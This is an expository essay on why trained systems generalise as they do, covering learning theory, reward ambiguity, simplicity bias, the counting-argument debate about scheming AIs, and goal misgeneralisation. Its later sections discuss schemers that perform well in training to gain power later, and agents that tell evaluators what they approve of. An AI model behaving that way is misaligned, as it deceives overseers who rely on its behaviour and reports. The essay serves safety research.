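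Suppose engineers write down a list of N candidate rules before they see any data, and then score every rule on n cases. Each rule has an error rate on those n cases and a true error rate, which is its error rate over the whole distribution. The probability that the two differ by more than ε for any rule on the list is at most

2N × e^(−2nε²)

With a million rules, 4,000 cases and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 0.004. Before drawing the sample, the engineers can be more than 99.5 per cent sure that whichever rule they pick will have a true error rate within five percentage points of the one they observe. They don't need to assume anything about which function produces the labels.

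This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, mainly because it makes the training and true error rates close without making either of them low. If coin tosses had produced the labels, the best of the million rules would be wrong on nearly half of the 4,000 training cases and about half of the new ones. A smaller reason is that the true error rate counts repeats of the training cases, which Wolpert leaves out.

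Wolpert also objects that the guarantee fixes the true function and considers all the samples that might have come from it, whereas a developer has one sample and doesn't know the function. In the coin-toss universe, a rule that fitted all 4,000 cases would have done so by luck and would still be wrong half the time afterwards. Such luck is rare enough that the guarantee still holds, but a developer who has found a perfect fit must judge whether a regular world or a freak sample better explains it. Few would hesitate to choose the regular world, since taking the freak sample seriously would mean giving up learning from experience.

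The restriction to one distribution matters much more in practice. If the teacher draws the pupil's exercises from the first 500 positions of the "+2" series, the rules "add 2 throughout" and "add 2 up to position 500, then add 4" both have a true error rate of zero on that distribution, so no number of further exercises from the same range will distinguish them.

A change in the proportions of familiar cases can raise a system's error rate as much as inputs from a new range can. Suppose a driving system makes no mistakes by day and fails in every night-time case, and night-time cases make up one per cent of its training distribution. Its true error rate on that distribution is one per cent. If its owners then do 60 per cent of their driving at night, it fails in 60 per cent of cases. The guarantee is still correct, because it covered only the training distribution.

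### Learning in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard for successful learning that doesn't use probabilities. Evidence arrives endlessly, one item at a time, and the learner makes a guess after each item. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this standard to Goodman's emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or the ones people find are green until some date, which could be any date, and blue from then on. A learner who guesses "always green" until a blue emerald appears will succeed in every such world, because the first blue emerald reveals the date of the change. A learner who always expects the change to come next will fail in the world where it never comes. So the standard favours "green" without treating "grue" as a defective word,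 and people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would reach the same conclusion. The conclusion depends on which worlds are possible, and for some other sets of worlds the same analysis favours "grue".

This gives a developer little practical guidance. If the change does come, the successful learner will have been wrong about the future on every day before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to describe the lack of any signal when a learner does settle on the truth.

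Gold wanted to model how children acquire a language, as *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) recounts, and his best-known results concern learners who see only correct sentences. A language in this theory is any set of strings, and whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all whole numbers, including negatives, and, for each n, the set of all whole numbers from −n upwards.

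An adversary can defeat any learner here. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 upwards". A learner that never makes that guess fails on that language. The adversary then adds −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner makes each of these guesses, the full list contains every integer, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the right answer, "all integers".

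As *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) states it, Gold's general result is that a learner cannot identify the languages in a collection from correct examples alone if the collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Dana Angluin later showed that identification is possible exactly when every language in the collection has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller language in the collection also contains. In the example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a lowest member, and one of the smaller languages starts at or below it. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), even the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise, do not all have tell-tales.

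Producing correct new strings is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can do the former for every countable list of candidate languages. In the example, a learner that always answers with a number one larger than any seen so far is never wrong, but it never identifies the language. A system can therefore extend a record correctly without having identified the rule behind it.

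This result has two limitations. First, the learner can choose safe outputs, while a deployed system has to answer whatever its users ask, and a user might ask whether −17 belongs to the language. Second, success "in the limit" need not come soon. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some families of languages the number of examples needed grows exponentially.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

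A developer who trains a system by reinforcement learning may want to know what it is pursuing as well as what it outputs. Even unlimited data from the same environment may not settle this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible when an observer knows everything about how an optimal agent behaves in one environment.

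One kind of freedom is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. So the new reward function ranks all policies from any starting state exactly as the old one did. This freedom is mostly harmless, because the cancellation works no matter how the environment behaves, provided the discount factor stays the same.

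A more serious kind of ambiguity shows up when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut that is dry half the time and flooded half the time. A reward of 10 for arriving by a dry path and 0 for a flooded one gives the shortcut an expected reward of 5. So does a reward of 215 for dry and −205 for flooded. The two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies as long as the chance of flooding stays the same. If the path is flooded three quarters of the time, the shortcut is worth 2.5 under the first and −100 under the second. Other pairs that average 5 could give it any value in the wetter climate.

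Skalse and colleagues proved this in general. If an action's consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, an inferred reward function can give that action any expected reward. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as the robot's do. Training also doesn't constrain the rewards for transitions that cannot occur in it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that changing the discount factor also removes any guarantee, but changing where the agent starts does no harm.

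Within a single environment, most of this ambiguity doesn't matter, because the competing reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Observing an agent in several environments with different dynamics can reduce it. A developer who had watched the robot in both climates could tell the two reward functions apart if only one of the functions made the shortcut worth taking.

Human values pose a similar problem. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a shopper who takes a can of anchovies. The shopper may like anchovies, or may think the can contains tuna. People also care about many things they never have occasion to show. Yet we can predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten their health. De Font-Reaulx argues that most values are means to more basic ones, and that an observer can use these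 connections to infer values that behavior hasn't revealed. The argument works well for people because we know their basic values fairly well, but it would help with a trained system only if we knew its basic goals.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define this problem for training. S is the set of training distributions, U is the goal the developers reward, and Ũ is some other goal. The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. The goals *diverge substantially* if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

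In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level require the same moves as long as the coin is always at the end. Friedl and colleagues use a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. It is trained on labels from a human engineer, all of which are right. The policies "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" therefore perform equally well in training, but they produce different labels for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

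Their lemma is that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal on S, then it may output one that competently pursues Ũ elsewhere. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. This agent is also optimal for U on the training distributions, because U and Ũ have the same optimal policies there, so the training method may output it. On some distribution outside training, whatever is best for Ũ is very bad for U, and the agent still pursues Ũ competently.

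The lemma shows that a bad outcome is possible if training does not distinguish between the agents that do equally well. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, it does not average over anything, so it gives no probabilities. A real training method has its own biases and may strongly favour one of these agents, for better or worse. Developers can also easily resolve the ambiguity between any particular pair of goals by training on one distribution where the goals' optimal policies differ. But they would have to think of the pair first, and in the code example they would also need to label bugs that their evaluator can't see.

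The result is worse when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every agent that is optimal for such feedback gives the answers the evaluator will approve of instead of the answers it believes. But here the rewards are wrong, so the record favours the bad policy rather than leaving the choice between policies open.

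### What behaviour can rule out

An observer who knows an agent's goal still cannot always predict what it will do in a new environment, because the agent may have learned any of several models of how the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how far an observer can narrow the possibilities. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions, their results and the utility, but not the model.

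An agent is called *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can prove there is at least one decision it will not take, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1, and the outcome Y is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. After training, the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives the outcomes in training and those that two possible causal models, A and B, predict for patients on the second drug.

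| Patient type | Z in training | Y in training, treatment 0 / 1 | Model A with Z fixed at 1, treatment 0 / 1 | Model B with Z fixed at 1, treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average Y | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

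Both models reproduce the training results perfectly, so a grounded system could have learned either. On the second drug, model A gives an expected utility of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, and model B gives 0.8 and 0.4, so a system with model A will choose treatment 1 and a system with model B will choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 anyway. They disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody observed those patients with a blood pressure of 1.

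Theorem 1 turns this into a test. Let z be the value at which the new environment fixes the variable, and let P(z) be how often it had that value in training. If the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the worst case for d, in which everyone whose blood pressure was not already z has a bad outcome. The right side is the best case for d*, in which all those people have a good outcome. If d still does better, then d is better than d* under every model that fits the record.

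In the example, 40 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, so if it fails for everyone else, its success rate is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so if it works for everyone else, its success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8. Treatment 1 could therefore be worse by up to 0.4. Treatment 0 could be worse by up to 0.8, because treatment 1's best case is 1 and treatment 0's worst case is 0.2. The record narrows the possible advantage of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the observer still can't rule out either treatment being worse.

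Now suppose that 90 per cent of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them. The worst case for treatment 1 becomes 0.9, and the best case for treatment 0 becomes 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Treatment 1 therefore has the higher success rate in every model that fits the record. The observer has proved what the system will do in an environment it has never encountered, without inspecting the system or knowing which model it learned.

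The positive half of the result is that weak predictability provides a safety guarantee when the observer can rule out the decision a developer fears. In the simple setting above, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure, the test can succeed only if more than half of the training cases already had the value that the new environment imposes. Observing a system grounded in several environments, such as one where some patients already take the second drug, can tighten the bounds further.

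Weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can rule out nothing. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example for several less extreme cases. The observer can rule out the other treatment only if a bound is above zero.

| Assumption | Least possible advantage of treatment 1 | Least possible advantage of treatment 0 |
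|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded, and Z is fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The new patients are older, and 90 per cent have Z = 1 | −0.55 or higher | −1 or higher |
| The system pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where Y is good | −0.64 or higher | −0.82 or higher |

The proxy row is the most relevant to goal-environment ambiguity, because a developer usually can't observe what utility a system is maximising. In that row, the system's goal is closely tied to the one the developer measures, so its behaviour still gives some information about what it will do elsewhere. If the developer can't assume any connection between the two goals, both bounds fall to −1, as they would if nobody had observed the system.

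## How the learner's bias selects an extension

Even when several rules fit the training history, training produces one network that behaves in one way. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour one extension over others that fit its data equally well. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any bias could not go beyond its examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reports that the biases Mitchell thought useful included knowledge of the subject, analogy with earlier learning, and a preference for simple rules. Engineers can build in such preferences, but a neural network's architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm give it a bias even if nobody chose one.

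### How training changes behaviour on uncovered cases

Many reinforcement learning systems learn by a method called *policy gradient*. Write θ for all the weights together and J(θ) for the average reward the system earns with them. If the system takes a single action and then receives a reward R, the formula is

∇J(θ) = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over the states s the system meets and the actions a it takes. In practice, the algorithm lets the system act and then adds η × R × ∇ log π(a | s) to the weights, where η is a small step size, so an action that earned a high reward becomes more probable in that state. For longer tasks, it sums one such term for each step.

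Every term comes from a state the system visited and an action it took there. If the system had separate weights for each state, like the rows of a table, training would not change its behaviour in states it never visited. But a network uses the same weights for every input, so an update for one input also changes its output for others.

In a simple game, an agent moves left or right. It receives two numbers, the first for the exit and the second for a coin. Each number's sign shows which side the object is on (positive for right, negative for left), and its magnitude shows how conspicuous the object is. In training, the exit and the coin are always on the same side, and the only inputs are (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving towards the two objects and 0 for moving away.

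The agent has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its score for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Under the policy-gradient update, a correct move on either input adds η × (1 − p) × (3, 1) to the weights, where p is the probability the agent gave to that move. A wrong move earns no reward and leaves the weights unchanged. Training can therefore move the weights only along the direction (3, 1).

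Two agents start with different weights, one with (0, 0) and the other with (−1, 3). Both give (3, 1) a score of 0, so both begin by moving at random. If they make the same moves, they get the same updates. We stop training when their score on (3, 1) reaches 5, by which point each agent's weights have changed by (1.5, 0.5).

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score on (3, 1) | Score on (3, −1) | Score on (1, −3) |
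|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | (0.5, 3.5) | 5 | −2 | −10 |

Both agents now move correctly in training more than 99 per cent of the time. The input (3, −1) is a conflict case, with the exit on the right and the coin on the left. On this input, the agent that started from (0, 0) goes towards the exit 98 per cent of the time, while the agent that started from (−1, 3) goes towards the coin 88 per cent of the time. Their training records are identical in every move and reward, so the difference comes entirely from their starting weights.

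Training raised both agents' scores on the conflict case by 4, from 0 to 4 and from −6 to −2, even though neither agent ever encountered that case. If we trained the second agent further, it would start to favour the exit in the conflict case once its score on (3, 1) passed 7.5, but its behaviour in training would only go from 99.3 to just over 99.9 per cent correct. No amount of training would change either agent's score on (1, −3), because that input is at right angles to (3, 1).

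In a network with several layers, the direction of each update also depends on the current weights, so training does not follow a straight line. But a similar rule holds for small steps. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, an update that raises f(x) changes the output for another input x′ roughly in proportion to ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), which measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. This product may be large even for two inputs that people consider unrelated.

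*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examines this for a controller that has to bring a physical system to rest. The system's state is a list of D numbers, and the controller has to bring them all to zero. The controller's weights all start at zero. The researchers trained it from some starting states and asked how it would do from others. They proved that it does nothing in a state at right angles to every state the system passed through in training.

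In some systems, a run never moves in a new direction, so the controller learns nothing about other starting states. But the researchers also constructed a system that drifts through all D directions in turn unless the controller stops it. After training from a single starting state, the controller's error from new ones is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times that of a controller that does nothing in new directions, where H is the number of steps in a run. With five dimensions, this limit is 64 per cent for runs of 5 steps and less than 3 per cent for runs of 45. The controller can handle the new starting states because the system drifted through them while the controller was still untrained, so training covered them.

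Results about one kind of learning may not carry over to another. In the game, the agent that started from (0, 0) ended with the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that give (3, 1) a score of 5. Gradient descent from zero generally finds the smallest weights that fit the training data when a linear predictor learns continuous labels in supervised learning. Razin and colleagues also found that, in control, the smallest-weight controller that does perfectly in training does nothing in new directions, and that policy gradient arrives at a different controller in the drifting system.

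### Shortcuts and gradient starvation

The agent that started from (0, 0) relied mostly on the exit, although the coin was an equally reliable guide in training. The exit contributed 4.5 of the agent's score of 5 on (3, 1), and the coin contributed 0.5. The exit's number was three times as large as the coin's, so its weight grew three times as fast, and each unit of that weight added three times as much to the score.

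The updates also shrank during training, because each one includes the factor 1 − p, which fell from 0.5 to below 0.01. As the agent learned to use the exit, it made fewer mistakes, so the updates that could have taught it to use the coin became smaller. If the agent had received only the coin's number, training to a score of 5 would have given the coin a weight of 5 instead of 0.5. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in neural networks in 2021 and called it *gradient starvation*.

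Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not in the situations where the system is meant to be used. A standard example is an image classifier whose training images show cows mostly on grass and which fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

Harshay Shah and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The trained networks classified new images almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, but hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles. The networks had learned to use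 only the digits, which are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

A network that uses a shortcut makes no mistakes on its training cases for another update to correct. Its behaviour would be wrong to a developer who wanted a vehicle classifier but satisfactory to one who wanted a digit classifier. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) therefore looks for the bias that best suits each kind of task, without assuming that a preference for simple functions is always best.

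### Simplicity as a prior probability

Bayes' rule gives one way to state a preference for simplicity exactly:

P(rule | record) = P(record | rule) × P(rule) / P(record)

The *prior*, P(rule), is the probability we give a rule before seeing the record. A description-length prior sets it in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits in the rule's shortest description. A rule of 10 bits then gets 2⁵ = 32 times the prior probability of a rule of 15 bits. If both rules fit the record equally well, P(record | rule) is the same for both, and the odds remain 32 to 1. Further cases on which the rules agree multiply both sides of the odds by the same factor, so even a million of them would leave the odds at 32 to 1, but one case on which the rules disagree can rule out one of them.

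In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed applying this idea to every possible computer program at once, weighting each program's predictions by the program's length. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the method's predictions eventually approach the true probabilities for any sequence whose probabilities a computer could calculate. But no computer can carry out the method.

The odds also depend on the language of the descriptions, just as Goodman held that simplicity in general depends on language. Suppose that in our language "all emeralds are always green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are always grue" takes 15, because we have to define "grue". For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the lengths would be reversed. They would start with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of grue, and no emerald examined before 2030 would change those odds.

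The usual reply relies on the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another, given a translator, so the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most the translator's length. That length is fixed, so it becomes unimportant on average as a sequence grows. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, a different choice of language can change the length of the shortest description by any amount. The preference for green came from a difference of 5 bits, and a real translator would be far longer.

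Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that any prior can be described as a simplicity bias if we invent a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable rules. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and contrasts it with Occam's razor, which holds that rules that are simple by some independent measure are more likely to be true. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore informative only if we fix the measure of simplicity beforehand.

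Preferring rules from a small family does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where 19 counts as 0 again. A learner has seen that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule x fits, and predicts that 0 goes to 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and predicts that 0 goes to 9. The first rule belongs to the family of straight lines and the second to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, each of which has only 361 members. Such a small family would rarely contain a perfect fit by luck, but this is as much a reason to trust the second rule as the first. The cubic family looks contrived because someone built it from the data, but if the true function were in it, a learner restricted to straight lines would do badly.

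Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity from the learner's position, as the length of the shortest program that can use everything the learner already has. For example, someone with a copy of Shakespeare's plays can specify the whole text of *Hamlet* with the words "Text of *Hamlet*". They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another method can do better than an ideal predictor based on this measure only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data to come. On this view, "green" is presumably simpler than "grue" for a language model because its training text is full of the word "green", which is close to Goodman's idea of entrenchment. The measure also has the same limits as entrenchment, since Ebtekar and colleagues show that success on past problems can't by itself justify a bias for the next one.

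Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method work. The proof that the method is reliable requires only that it give some weight to every candidate, and the same predictor can be written without using short descriptions. This is an objection to using simplicity to justify trust in predictions. Whether real networks are biased toward simplicity is a separate question that researchers can test.

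### The evidence from networks

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran an early test in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their small network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. That gives 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, almost all of which the network could represent. The researchers chose the network's weights at random many times and recorded which function each choice produced. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The functions that came up often all had low complexity. The researchers had not trained these networks, so the bias came from the architecture and the way they drew the weights.

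Some property other than a bias toward simplicity might still have explained why trained networks did well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, therefore varied the strength of the bias. In one type of network, a larger spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers trained networks with the stronger and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training cases, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest.

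Both versions of the network did badly on very complex targets. On simple targets, the version with the stronger bias did much better, even though the other version also gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This advantage was too small because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely as a group, even though each one remains very improbable.

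Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict what trained networks would learn. Their prior was how often random weights produce functions of each complexity. The prediction matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs per target. This suggests that, in small networks like these, simple functions occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data, so the learning algorithm does not have to search for them.

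Later work has looked for the reasons. Ebtekar and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. In 2026 Jacot suggested a different mechanism. Under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of the weights in a common type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether ordinary training keeps that measure small. It is also unknown whether the bias favours short programs in general or only narrow networks and small circuits.

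The test inputs in the seven-input experiments came from the same list of 128 as the training inputs, so these results mainly concern cases within the training distribution. In a conflict case, a simplicity bias may favour the wrong rule. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests that this is why the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. "Go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", and so may restrict fewer of the weights. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to hit the surface. This is a guess, and the post reports no experiment to test it. A commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how much of the weight space each solution occupies, which would fit gradient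 starvation better.

### The dispute over counting arguments

If simple functions are common among the possible weights, one might predict a system's goals by asking which kind of goal is most common. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies this reasoning to *schemers*, systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that does well because it wants coins must have a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now would help it get through training with that goal intact. By this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well, so if we know nothing else, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

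Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and does not fully accept it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each system that does well. Similarly, if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, counting restaurants is a poor way to guess where he ate. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more persuasive, while calling it "unprincipled and informal". In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a good reason to think that training would avoid it.

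A large number of scheming goals may also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run might have a million. But this only helps if something in training favours the non-schemer, and a perfect schemer would receive exactly the same reward as a sincere system. Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming takes extra reasoning, which uses up time or capacity and so lowers the schemer's performance.

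Evan Hubinger argued in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), that deceptive systems are the default outcome. Hubinger defined a kind of model as simpler if it takes fewer bits to specify a model of that kind, and used the number of such models as a first estimate of simplicity. By this estimate, there is essentially only one way for a model to share the designers' values in exactly the form the designers hold them, but more ways for it to behave well for some other reason.

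Belrose and Pope's addition example replied to arguments of this kind. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the idea that we should assign all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as with Bertrand's random lines.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would save the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. That might rescue the counting argument if a system had a separate component that held its goal and drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope, who regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, think such a component is unlikely. They expect a network to learn many habits that different contexts trigger. They also argue that even if a system contains an explicit objective, the system as a whole might not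 pursue it. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice suit. If it searched harder, they would expect absurd plans that exploit the predictor's flaws, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers.

Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that real networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. This evidence is relevant but limited, because language models often change their answers completely when a single word such as "not" is added or removed. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises on its own in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

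Hubinger and others replied that we should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Suppose that all programs are 20 bits long and that any bits a rule doesn't need can take any value. A 10-bit rule leaves 10 bits free and so has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs, while a 15-bit rule leaves 5 free and has 32. The ratio is again 32 to 1, so counting programs gives the same odds as the description-length prior. If we count this way, we should expect networks to learn addition, and the example no longer refutes counting arguments in general. Critics answered that results about programs need not carry over to neural networks. The experiments with seven-input networks provide some evidence that they do, at least for small networks and simple tasks.

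One participant in the discussion below the essay asked what counting adds once we weight goals by their simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The number of goals still matters, but only after weighting. If one sincere goal took 10 bits to describe and each scheming goal took 15, 32 scheming goals would match the sincere one, and 1,024 would outweigh it by 32 to 1. To use this argument, we would need to know both the number of such goals and the length of their descriptions.

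Carlsmith has tried to estimate how much simpler a model could be if training gave it a schemer's goal instead of a goal like honesty. If a model with a trillion weights used 1 per cent of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept would take about a million weights. But a schemer must also understand honesty in order to appear honest, so the only saving is in marking a different stored concept as the goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight per bit the saving is at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

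Such a saving hardly matters if simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses. But under a description-length prior, a saving of 50 bits would favour the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The strength of the simplicity argument therefore depends heavily on how training selects for simplicity. Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal, we should expect schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as making as much hydrogen as possible, and he finds this hard to believe.

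Belrose and Pope answer the simplicity argument with a parody of it. A network that memorises its training data could output a constant for every other input, which sounds simpler than generalising, yet networks do generalise. The parallel is weak, because a memorising network has to store its data. For the 992 addition problems, the answers alone would take about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. A schemer does not need such a list, since it can work out what its trainers want and do that. But it must be able to plan and deceive, abilities that a sincere system may need less. A commenter argued that this difference would be small in a very capable system, which would be able to plan and deceive anyway. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much extra machinery scheming would require in a system that can already plan.

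The two sides are closer than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. When a critic complained that the title overstated the conclusion, Belrose replied that "no evidence" is a fair way to describe a negligible amount of evidence. *Counting arguments in AI safety* allows that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the counting is from how developers train systems. A commenter there who defended counting guessed that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would have almost no chance of being friendly, but that one built on a model pretrained on human text would have about a 20 per cent chance, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The commenter admitted to making up the numbers on the spot, and said that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the odds.

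## Goal misgeneralisation: definition and first experiments

Counting arguments are attempts to predict a system's goal before it is trained. Researchers can also train a system on a task with an obvious proxy goal, move it to situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and see which one it pursues. Evan Hubinger and others argued in 2019 that a trained agent might competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced the first demonstrations of this, which came from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published them in full in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the name "goal misgeneralisation" from a group at DeepMind, whose own examples appeared in *Goal Misgeneralization* in October 2022.

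### A wrong goal, a missing skill or a wrong reward

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in cases its training did not cover. The system's competence distinguishes this from capability failure. An agent that loses its skills in a new level of CoinRun gets stuck or runs into an enemy. The agent that ran past the coin avoided enemies and obstacles as well as it had in training, and reached the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation is more dangerous than capability failure, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

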